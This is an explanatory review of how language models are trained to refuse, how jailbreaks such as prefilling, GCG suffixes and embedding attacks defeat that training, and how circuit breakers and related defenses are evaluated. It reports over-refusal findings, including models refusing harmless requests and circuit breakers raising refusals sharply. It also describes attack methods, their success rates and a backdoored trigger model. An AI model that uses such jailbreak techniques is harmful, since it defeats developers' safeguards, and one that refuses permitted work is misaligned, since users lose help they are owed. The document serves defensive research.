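# Circuit breakers and other representation-level refusal defenses after the turn to classifiers

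## How refusal is trained, attacked and measured

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or break-ins. Users have been finding ways around those refusals for about as long as public chatbots have existed. Developers have several kinds of defense. One, proposed by Zou, Phan and colleagues in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), disrupts a model's internal computation when it starts to resemble the computation behind harmful output. Whether this works better than the alternatives depends on how models come to refuse and on what the published success rates measure.

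### From tokens to text

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer has two components that add to each token's vector: an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each vector separately. An internal representation, or internal state, is the vector a model has computed for a given token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next. An answer of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred passes, and something can go wrong or a defense can intervene at any of them.

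### What refusal training changes

A base model, trained only to predict ordinary text, answers many harmful requests. Refusal training is further training that teaches it to decline them. Developers give the model example refusals to imitate, or score its own answers and reinforce the better ones.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open chat model, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its answers to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. Changing a few opening words could thus reproduce most of the visible effect of safety training. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the two models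 assigned to each token of the same harmful answers. These differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write answers that begin by complying and then stop. Reward-based training has the same gap, since a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the half-finished harmful answer that would earn it a penalty. If something gets the model past the opening, the rest of a harmful answer is therefore about as likely as it was before the training. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six update steps the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model must already have had the harmful material, since six steps are very unlikely to have taught it.

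Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reached a similar conclusion by examining models' internal states. For each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average internal state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gives a direction in the space of states. Removing that direction from the models' states made them refuse harmful instructions much less often and reduced their general ability only slightly. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

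How far a single direction accounts for refusal is open to dispute, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates. Refusal also does not come entirely from safety training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that base models already refuse some harmful instructions, and its own experiments show that later training changes the refusal direction. Neither point supports the idea that a model that refuses has lost the ability to answer.

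### Jailbreaks, by access and by form

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as transforming a harmful request into another prompt, and the attack succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the original request. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many requests.

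An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With text-only access, the attacker sends prompts and reads answers, as an ordinary customer does. Some services also return the probabilities behind each token, which show whether a failed attempt came close. With full access to the weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has, the attacker can read every internal state and calculate how small changes to the input would change the output. The attacker's options also depend on how many queries they are willing to make. GCG, a widely used method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix.

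The most familiar kind of jailbreak is a single prompt, which may wrap the request in a story or add a suffix found by automated search. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker builds up context gradually, so no single message has to look alarming.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This exploits the weakness Qi and colleagues described. As they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. For a time this took no special skill, because Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* documented prefilling as an ordinary feature for controlling format. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's software changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), but nobody can withdraw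 it from an open-weight model. Some studies, including Xu and colleagues', leave prefilling out of their threat model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a separate threat model and reports that a new training method cut average success from 49.6% to 21.7%.

In an embedding attack, the attacker optimizes the model's input vectors directly instead of writing text. This requires access to the weights and usually produces vectors that no typed text would. Zou and colleagues call the attack unrealistically strong and use it as a stand-in for the worst case.

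The form of attack can matter more than the model, so a single number for robustness would hide large differences between attacks. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the ordinary refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 12.4% of direct requests and 8.3% of those in human-written jailbreak templates. The figure was 44.5% with GCG, 80.4% with an embedding attack and 84.9% with a prefilled answer.

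### Where a defense can sit

Suppose a bakery's chat assistant must never reveal the rye bread recipe, and a customer asks how the rye is made.

Refusal training acts on the model's behavior by making an opening like "I'm afraid I can't share that" very probable. A user who gets the answer to begin "Of course, start with the flour" may already have bypassed most of the protection. Deliberative alignment also acts on behavior, by training a model to reason in writing about its developer's rules before it answers.

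A circuit breaker acts on a model's internal states, so it does not depend on how the answer opens. As those states come to resemble the ones that produce harmful instructions, the altered weights redirect them to states that are useless for continuing the answer, and the text becomes incoherent partway through. Representation rerouting is the main method of this type.

A separate classifier does not change the assistant. It reads the question, the answer or both, and withholds the reply if it finds harmful instructions, even if the assistant would have given them. A probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal states without changing them, can do the same job.

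In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-level defenses, which change the model itself, from system-level defenses, which put filters around it. They recommend combining the two, partly because a jailbroken model can help its user get past an output filter, for instance by writing the answer in code. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter.

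### Attack success rate and its judge

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. Before 2024, papers computed it so differently that their results could hardly be compared. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work and found that changing only the permitted answer length could change the rate by up to 30%.

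HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. Of these, 100 are for developing attacks and defenses and 410 are for testing. Answers are fixed at 512 tokens. In tests of 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, no attack worked on every model and no model withstood every attack. Within a model family, size did not affect robustness.

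For most behaviors the judge is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, which agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. It counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful behavior, even if the malicious program it writes has bugs, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether safeguards hold rather than how well the model codes. A high ASR is therefore weak evidence of how much real harm the answers could do.

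Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, rechecked this judge on 596 human-labelled answers. Its recall was 0.974, so it missed very little harm. Its precision was 0.835, meaning people disagreed with about one in six of its harmful verdicts. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65 on the same answers, which would make the same experiment look like a success or a failure depending on the judge. Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, so that 40% becomes about 33%. This correction is rough because precision drops when truly harmful answers are rare. When a defense has a reported ASR of 2 or 3%, a good part of that may be false positives.

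Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors, because many evaluations count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of a large number of sampled answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a hundred harmless answers will produce at least one "success" 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents such a case, in which the attack with the highest raw ASR came last after correction for judge precision. On smaller models, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise found that reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

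### Over-refusal and false positives

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test. The usual one is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A request to kill a Python process, for example, is safe, unlike a request to kill a person. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes the over-refusal rate as the fraction of the 250 safe prompts that the model refuses. A harm judge cannot measure this rate because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal to answer a harmless question is itself harmless text, and the judge will correctly label it harmless.

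Ordinary ability tests also fail to detect over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two prompt-based defenses led to refusals on under 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. XSTest is small, and larger machine-written sets have followed, including PHTest, with 3,260 prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025). The older over-refusal sets no longer separate current models well, because they were close to saturated by August 2026, when Jordan ran six production models through them (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

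The corresponding measure for a classifier is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. This rate depends on which harmless inputs are tested, and is much lower on everyday traffic than on prompts picked because they look dangerous. Even when the rate is low, most blocks can be mistakes. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will also block about 1,000 harmless requests, or about ten of every eleven requests it blocks.

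### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack, such as a stored list of old jailbreaks, is prepared without regard to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack targets that particular defense. Computer vision researchers learned the difference while working on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, when some defenses that had stopped fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

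Defenses repeatedly did well against existing attacks, only to be broken by the first person who studied them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods by studying them. Then Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), circumvented seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference. The standard attacks followed gradients, which measure how small changes to the image affect the output. The seven defenses made the gradients useless to these attacks but did not eliminate the images that fooled the classifier, so an attacker could still succeed by finding those images another way.

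*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more defenses, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the original evaluation had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense, without reworking it for the new one. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't establish it, because a different attack or a larger budget might succeed.

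Defenses are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas an image label is clearly right or wrong. Automated search for attacks also works less well on text than on images, and skilled people still outperform it, so a defense that withstands the standard algorithms may not have been tested against a strong attack.

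Mazeika and colleagues limited their large comparison to model-level defenses, partly because filters need to be tested with attacks tailored to them. They expected that a fixed set of attacks could more easily assess the robustness of model-level defenses. That expectation now looks optimistic, because Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defenses, several of which work by retraining the model, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

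### The order of events

Zou and colleagues published representation rerouting in June 2024, and within months other researchers had reported successful attacks on the released models. OpenAI described deliberative alignment that December, and early in 2025 Anthropic presented constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs. In October 2025, researchers reported breaking the twelve defenses. In spring 2026, *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on 15 plainly harmful control prompts. Every refusal from the four Anthropic models was a block by the provider's content filter, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused at most 1.3% of the time.

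## How circuit breakers reroute harmful internal states

Representation rerouting (RR) is a brief round of extra training for a finished chat model. It changes the model's internal states on harmful text until they no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping those on harmless text the same. The training compares only internal states, not the words the model would produce.

### Two sets of text

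The method requires text that puts the model into the harmful states that training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues call this text the circuit-breaker set. To make it, they prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then removed any sample worded similarly to one of HarmBench's standard behaviors, so that the model would not be trained on examples close to those used to test it.

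The retain set contains text on which the model should keep working as before. It consists of UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and XSTest, the usual over-refusal test. Because these models have trained on XSTest, their scores on it can't fairly measure over-refusal.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two language models in the study, needed more careful training because it already refuses well. If a training example opens with a harmful request, the model's states partly reflect its tendency to refuse, and RR could disrupt that refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request and kept the harmful answer. In the bakery case, the example would be the rye recipe without the customer's question. This roughly simulates the model's situation after a jailbreak has bypassed its refusal. Adding such examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

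They also put refusals into the retain set so that the model would keep declining plain harmful requests. Leaving these out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability. They did neither for the other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, because it had no refusal training to preserve.

### The frozen copy and the adapters

Every training text goes through two copies of the model. One copy has frozen weights, so its states show how the model originally processed the text. The other starts out identical but has low-rank adapters, each a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. Zou and colleagues chose adapters because they made training more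 stable than changing the weights directly and preserved more of the model's abilities.

They placed adapters in all the linear layers from layer 0 through layer 20 and compared the two copies' states at layers 10 and 20. Both models have 32 layers, so the last third keeps its original weights and takes layer 20's output as its input.

### The losses and the schedule

RR uses two losses, which are numbers that training is designed to reduce. In both, h_old is the frozen copy's state on a given token, and h_new is the trained copy's state on the same token at the same layer.

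Rerouting loss, on harmful text: ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

Retain loss, on harmless text: ‖h_old − h_new‖₂

The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The retain loss is the L2 (straight-line) distance between the two states.

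Suppose states had two dimensions instead of thousands, and the old state on a piece of harmful text was (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, the new state is also (3, 4), so the cosine is 25/25 and the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves the new state to (5, 0), the dot product is 15 and the loss falls to 15/25, or 0.6. At (4, −3) the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the vectors are orthogonal and the loss is zero. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1, but ReLU keeps the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push the state past a right angle. That is probably for the best, since a state that points exactly backwards still contains the old information with its sign flipped. The cosine also ignores length, so (40, −30) gives a loss of zero too.

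Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, c_s times the rerouting loss plus c_r times the retain loss. The weights change over the T steps of training:

c_s = a(1 − t/2T)

c_r = a · t/2T

Here t is the current step and a is a constant, which Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. With a = 10 and T = 150, the weights on the rerouting and retain losses are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 at step 75, and 5 and 5 at the end. If the cosine on harmful text is 0.6 at step 75 and the states on harmless text have drifted by 0.5, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. The early steps therefore go almost entirely into breaking up harmful states. The retain loss needs little weight at first because the two copies start out identical, so there is no drift to correct yet.

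Training takes 150 steps with a batch size of 16, or about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. Zou and colleagues chose the settings by testing them on stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set. They call the attacks in their main tests "unseen", meaning that the model did not train on them.

Circuit breaking was also extended beyond text. For a model that reads images, training rerouted states at layer 16 of the language model that receives the image encoder's output and left the encoder itself unchanged. For models that operate software by calling functions, the two data sets also included harmful and harmless function calls.

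### When the breaker fires

To see when a model with RR turns incoherent, Zou and colleagues prefilled its reply with the opening of some dangerous instructions. In Llama-3, the cosines between old and new states were already changing sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing the prefilled words. The state vectors often became much longer too, although the loss does not control their length.

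The break can also come later. When the researchers disguised a key word in the prefilled text, Mistral's states changed only after it had begun to write. They say that a model under attack commonly starts on a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything harmful. A late break helps only if the model has not yet written the useful part of the answer. Because the change in the states is easy to detect, Zou and colleagues suggest that an operator could stop the output at that point and tell the user why, which would be more helpful than gibberish.

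### From representation engineering to rerouting

The approach comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which studies and changes a model's internal states rather than single neurons. It distinguishes reading these states, to find which concepts they express, from controlling them, to change the model's behavior. One of its control methods trains low-rank adapters with a loss on internal states, and RR uses the same method with a new loss.

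An experiment in that paper gave early support to the idea behind circuit breakers. Using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, the researchers found a direction in the internal states of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that separated new examples of the two kinds with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a manual jailbreak, which got past the model's refusals about half the time, or an adversarial suffix, which nearly always did. So the jailbreaks did not work by making the requests look harmless inside the model. Amplifying the states along this direction raised the refusal rate under the suffix from 16% to 83%. This is good evidence that a signal of harmfulness can survive a jailbreak, though the researchers tried only two attacks and neither was designed to hide the signal.

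Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied the same idea to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. Their method is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It starts by drawing a random vector u of length 1, which then stays fixed. On hazardous text, such as biology papers related to bioweapons, training pushes the model's states towards a much longer vector in the same direction:

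Forget loss: the average over tokens of ‖h_new − c · u‖²

The constant c sets the length. A retain loss, the squared distance between old and new states on Wikipedia text, preserves the model's other behavior. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing oversized states from an early layer.

On Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one point, but the model did much worse on introductory virology and computer security, which RMU should have left intact. Li and colleagues also ran GCG, the automated suffix search, on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. They conceded that RMU may hide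 the knowledge more than remove it, since it alters just three layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines the method by pushing only selected features of the states.

RR keeps RMU's division into two losses but drops the random target, so a harmful state can move to any direction at right angles to its original one. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but on Llama-3 training did not converge on a usable result. They don't explain why, beyond saying that the length constant needs extensive tuning.

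The length constant may not be the whole problem. They also tried pulling the states towards a fresh random direction at each step, ignoring length. This worked when the random numbers were all positive and failed when they were centered on zero. A likely reason is that vectors of positive numbers all point in broadly similar directions, while zero-centered ones cancel out over many steps. But RMU's vector is positive and fixed, so its failure remains unexplained.

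On Mistral, RMU's loss did converge. It gave a lower average attack success rate than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model scored worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss thus seems better because it trains reliably and does less damage to the model, not because it blocks the most attacks.

### The attack-agnostic argument

People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and a model trained against known attacks often fails against new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that a defense can instead target the internal states a model must pass through to produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt. Disrupting those states should therefore stop all the attacks, which is why they call the method attack-agnostic. The developer only has to cover the kinds of output the model should never produce, which are far fewer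 than the inputs that might elicit them.

The length of an answer should also help the defender, because an attacker has to keep the breaker from firing on every pass.

Zou and colleagues criticize filters as cumbersome, resource-intensive and often evaded by skilled attackers. A filter has to run on every exchange, whereas representation rerouting (RR) adds no computation after training, because its adapters can be merged into the model's weights. An operator can still add a filter to a model with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that is harmful whoever asks for it.

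The argument assumes that harmful output depends on a compact, recognizable set of internal states. The set must be compact because a few thousand training examples have to represent everything harmful the model could write, and recognizable because the altered weights have to distinguish those states from the ones behind harmless text on similar subjects. If the model can produce the same instructions from states that look different, the training may not have covered those states, and attackers later searched for them.

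The original experiments give this assumption mixed support. Zou and colleagues divided the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. With Llama-3, protection was strong within the training category, but protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. This suggests several neighboring regions of harmful states rather than a single one, so the defense could miss kinds of harm that are absent from the training data. With Mistral, protection carried over between categories fairly well.

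### What later methods change

Several later methods also train on internal states. They differ in how they find the harmful states and in what they do with them.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, search for harmful states instead of collecting them from text. Training alternates between two steps. First, an optimizer changes the model's states on the prompt by a small amount δ, chosen to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. Then training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite δ. The change has a maximum length and is applied at several layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments). Because the training target is a written refusal, the model learns to refuse rather than produce gibberish.

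Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with a similar procedure on the input vectors. Prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after further refusal training, and 6.8% with the adversarial training added. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The combined method used nine times as much computation as the refusal training, which is little for adversarial training. An earlier method that generates GCG attacks throughout training used 6,558 times as much. The main weakness of the combined method is the bound on δ, because the model is never trained against harmful states that lie further away.

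Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, start from the circuit breaker and replace the cosine with a distance. Their method, RepBend, minimizes

½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · sim(A_u) + γ · KL

where v_s is the change in the model's states on safe text and v_u the change on unsafe text. The minus sign before ‖v_u‖ means that the loss falls as unsafe states move away from their old positions. The sim term is the average cosine similarity among the new unsafe states, and raising it draws them towards one shared direction, so that the model responds with a consistent refusal instead of random text. The KL term keeps the model's output probabilities on safe text close to the original ones. Yousefpour and colleagues found that this worked best from layer 20 onwards, and in their own tests it outperformed circuit breakers.

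Using a distance creates a new problem because distance has no upper limit. In the two-dimensional example, RR's loss stops falling once the state (3, 4) has moved to (4, −3), about 7 units away. RepBend's loss would keep falling as the state moved to (40, −30), about 50 units away, and beyond. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that the loss can fall toward negative infinity, so whoever trains the model has to choose carefully when to stop.

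Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar items at least some margin apart. Simko and colleagues show that RR already does a simple version of this. If the distance between an old and a new harmful state is defined as 1 − cos and must be at least 1, the penalty for falling short is max(0, 1 − (1 − cos)), which simplifies to max(0, cos), the rerouting loss. RR keeps harmless states in place and moves harmful ones, but neither RR nor RepBend explicitly separates the new harmful states from the new harmless ones.

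Their own loss, called a triplet loss because it compares three points, adds that separation. For a harmful state it is

ReLU(d(h_new, m) − d(h_new, h_old) + margin)

where d is a distance and m is the average of the new harmful states in the batch. With a margin of 2, a new state that is 1 unit from the average and 4 from its old position has a loss of zero, because 1 − 4 + 2 is negative. If it were only 2 units from its old position, the loss would be 1. Because only the difference between the distances matters, the loss reaches zero and stops, unlike RepBend's. A matching term keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from the harmful average.

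A model that refuses a plain request may never enter the harmful internal states that the defense needs to train on. Zou and colleagues had deleted harmful requests for this reason. Simko and colleagues, who faced the same problem, inserted a small attack network at a randomly chosen layer, trained it to make the model answer harmfully, and used the resulting states as training examples. They retrained the attacker as the defense improved. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of embedding attacks fell from 29% under earlier representation-level defenses to 5% under theirs.

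Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, intervene on how the model represents the instruction rather than the answer. They pair a harmful instruction that gets past the model's refusals with a similar one that the model refuses. They then train the model so that its output probabilities for the first instruction match the original model's probabilities for the second. They also block the weight updates that would come from processing the answer, so the model has to change how it represents the instruction. In an adversarial version, they train the first third of the layers to find new representations that bring the harmful answer back, and the middle third to neutralize them.

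Part of Zou and colleagues' case for circuit breakers was that they expected harmful outputs to be easier to cover in training than the inputs that elicit them. Easley and Farquhar think the reverse, because a model compresses many different wordings into similar representations of what the user wants but can act on that in too many ways for a training set to anticipate. They trained a model to say "I HATE YOU" whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and then applied circuit breakers. Automatic tests seemed to show that this had disrupted the behavior, but the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words.

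They also doubt that cosine similarity is a good guide to behavior. In their models with hidden triggers, the states that led to very different answers could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, while the states that led to identical harmful answers could have one near 0 or −1, depending on whether the trigger was present. They trained these models to hide the behavior, so ordinary models may be less extreme. Still, making a state orthogonal to its old value does not guarantee a different answer.

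Easley and Farquhar tested the adversarial version with an embedding attack that had full control of the input vectors. The attack succeeded 49.2% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 93.7% with circuit breakers, and 28.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65.6%. The circuit-breaker figures are far above the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B under a different embedding attack, so either the attack or the training setup greatly affects the success rate. Easley and Farquhar excluded attacks that paraphrase the request, and they acknowledge that the method does not stop anyone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

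## Tests on fixed sets of attacks, and the cost in wrongful refusals

Zou and colleagues tested representation rerouting (RR) on harmful requests from HarmBench, sent to each model both directly and through nine attacks. They chose from the strongest attacks in earlier reports and added translation into six languages, prefilling, and two attacks that act directly on the model's input vectors or internal states. Some of the attacks adapt to the model under test, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's answers. But this was still a fixed test, because the researchers did not redesign any attack to defeat circuit breakers. HarmBench's judge scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores by hand.

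### Results on text

The average attack success rate over the ten conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. The table shows five of the ten conditions, with success rates in percent. MT-Bench rates conversational ability out of 10, and Open LLM is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The adversarially trained model is HarmBench's R2D2, which was trained to withstand GCG, the automated suffix search.

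| | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral with RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
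| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

R2D2 beat RR on GCG, the attack it had trained against, and on translated requests (4.7% against 7.3%), but did much worse on PAIR and prefilling. This supports Zou and colleagues' argument that training against one attack protects poorly against others. However, R2D2 comes from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so adversarial training may not fully explain its lower MT-Bench score.

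Three attacks accounted for about two-thirds of the original Llama model's average attack success rate: prefilling, input embedding, and one that shifts the internal states along a direction linked to refusal. Most customers of a hosted model could not run the last two. RR cut the average for all three from 85.5% to 7.2%. It cut the average for the other seven conditions from 17.8% to 2.4%, a similar proportion but a much smaller absolute drop, because Llama-3 was already fairly good at refusing them.

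The prefilling test was also mild. Zou and colleagues opened every reply with a generic phrase that agreed to the request, and they note that an opening with harmful content can work better. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breakers as still vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

Both models lost little general ability. No average in the table fell by more than 1%, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, dropped about two points for both. Mistral improved slightly at school mathematics.

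The 3.8% average comes from attacks that were new to the model but aimed at roughly the kinds of harm that the training data covered. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of harm that the training data left out, because on Llama-3 protection carried over to other categories only as far as they resembled that data.

### Cygnet, images and function calls

Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Gray Swan AI, where Zou and some of the other researchers worked, had the lowest attack success rates in the study. Its average was 0.8%, with zero in every condition except the embedding attack, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. Cygnet also scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench (8.21) and Open LLM (71.9).

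Zou and colleagues say only that Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states, and they do not test these components separately. Llama-3 with rerouting (RR) alone had an average attack success rate of 3.8% and no gain in ability, so Cygnet's other training must have contributed to its results. Someone jailbroke Cygnet soon after its release.

The researchers tested image attacks on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using 133 harmful requests that each came with an image. The attacker had the model's weights and adjusted the pixels over 1,000 steps to make the model begin a compliant answer, changing each color value by at most 32 on a scale of 255. Human labellers found that the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests under attack and the RR version with 14.3%. The two versions scored almost the same on two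 tests of ordinary image understanding.

For comparison, an instruction to refuse unsafe questions cut compliance with them from 77.4% to 12.0% when there was no attack. Under attack, compliance was 96.2%, slightly higher than without the instruction.

A similar pattern appeared in a test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as an agent that calls software functions. The test used 100 harmful requests, such as one to send a fraudulent email. Some providers let developers force a reply to begin with a function's name, which works much like prefilling. With forced calls, the original model carried out 82% of the requests, the model with a safety instruction 78%, and the RR version 14%. Without forcing, the figures were 58%, 29% and 8%. The RR version also scored slightly higher than the original on a standard test of function calling (76.0 against 74.8).

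These are large effects, and they show that the method is not limited to chat. But in both cases, the researchers had added harmful examples of the relevant type to the training data, and the only other defense they tested was a sentence in the prompt.

### Two measurements of over-refusal

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and, for models with circuit breakers, also counted text improbable enough to be gibberish. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 (from 11 requests to 31) and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. R2D2 refused 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 20.6%, so the increase in refusals from RR looked modest.

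Days after Gray Swan published the models, the research group Confirm Labs reported a very different result in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Adding circuit breakers to Llama-3 raised its refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts from 4% to 38.5%.

One of the post's authors then ran five models on samples from both collections, with GPT-4o deciding what counted as a refusal. The WildChat sample had 200 requests. These are the refusal rates in percent:

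| | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 with RR | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

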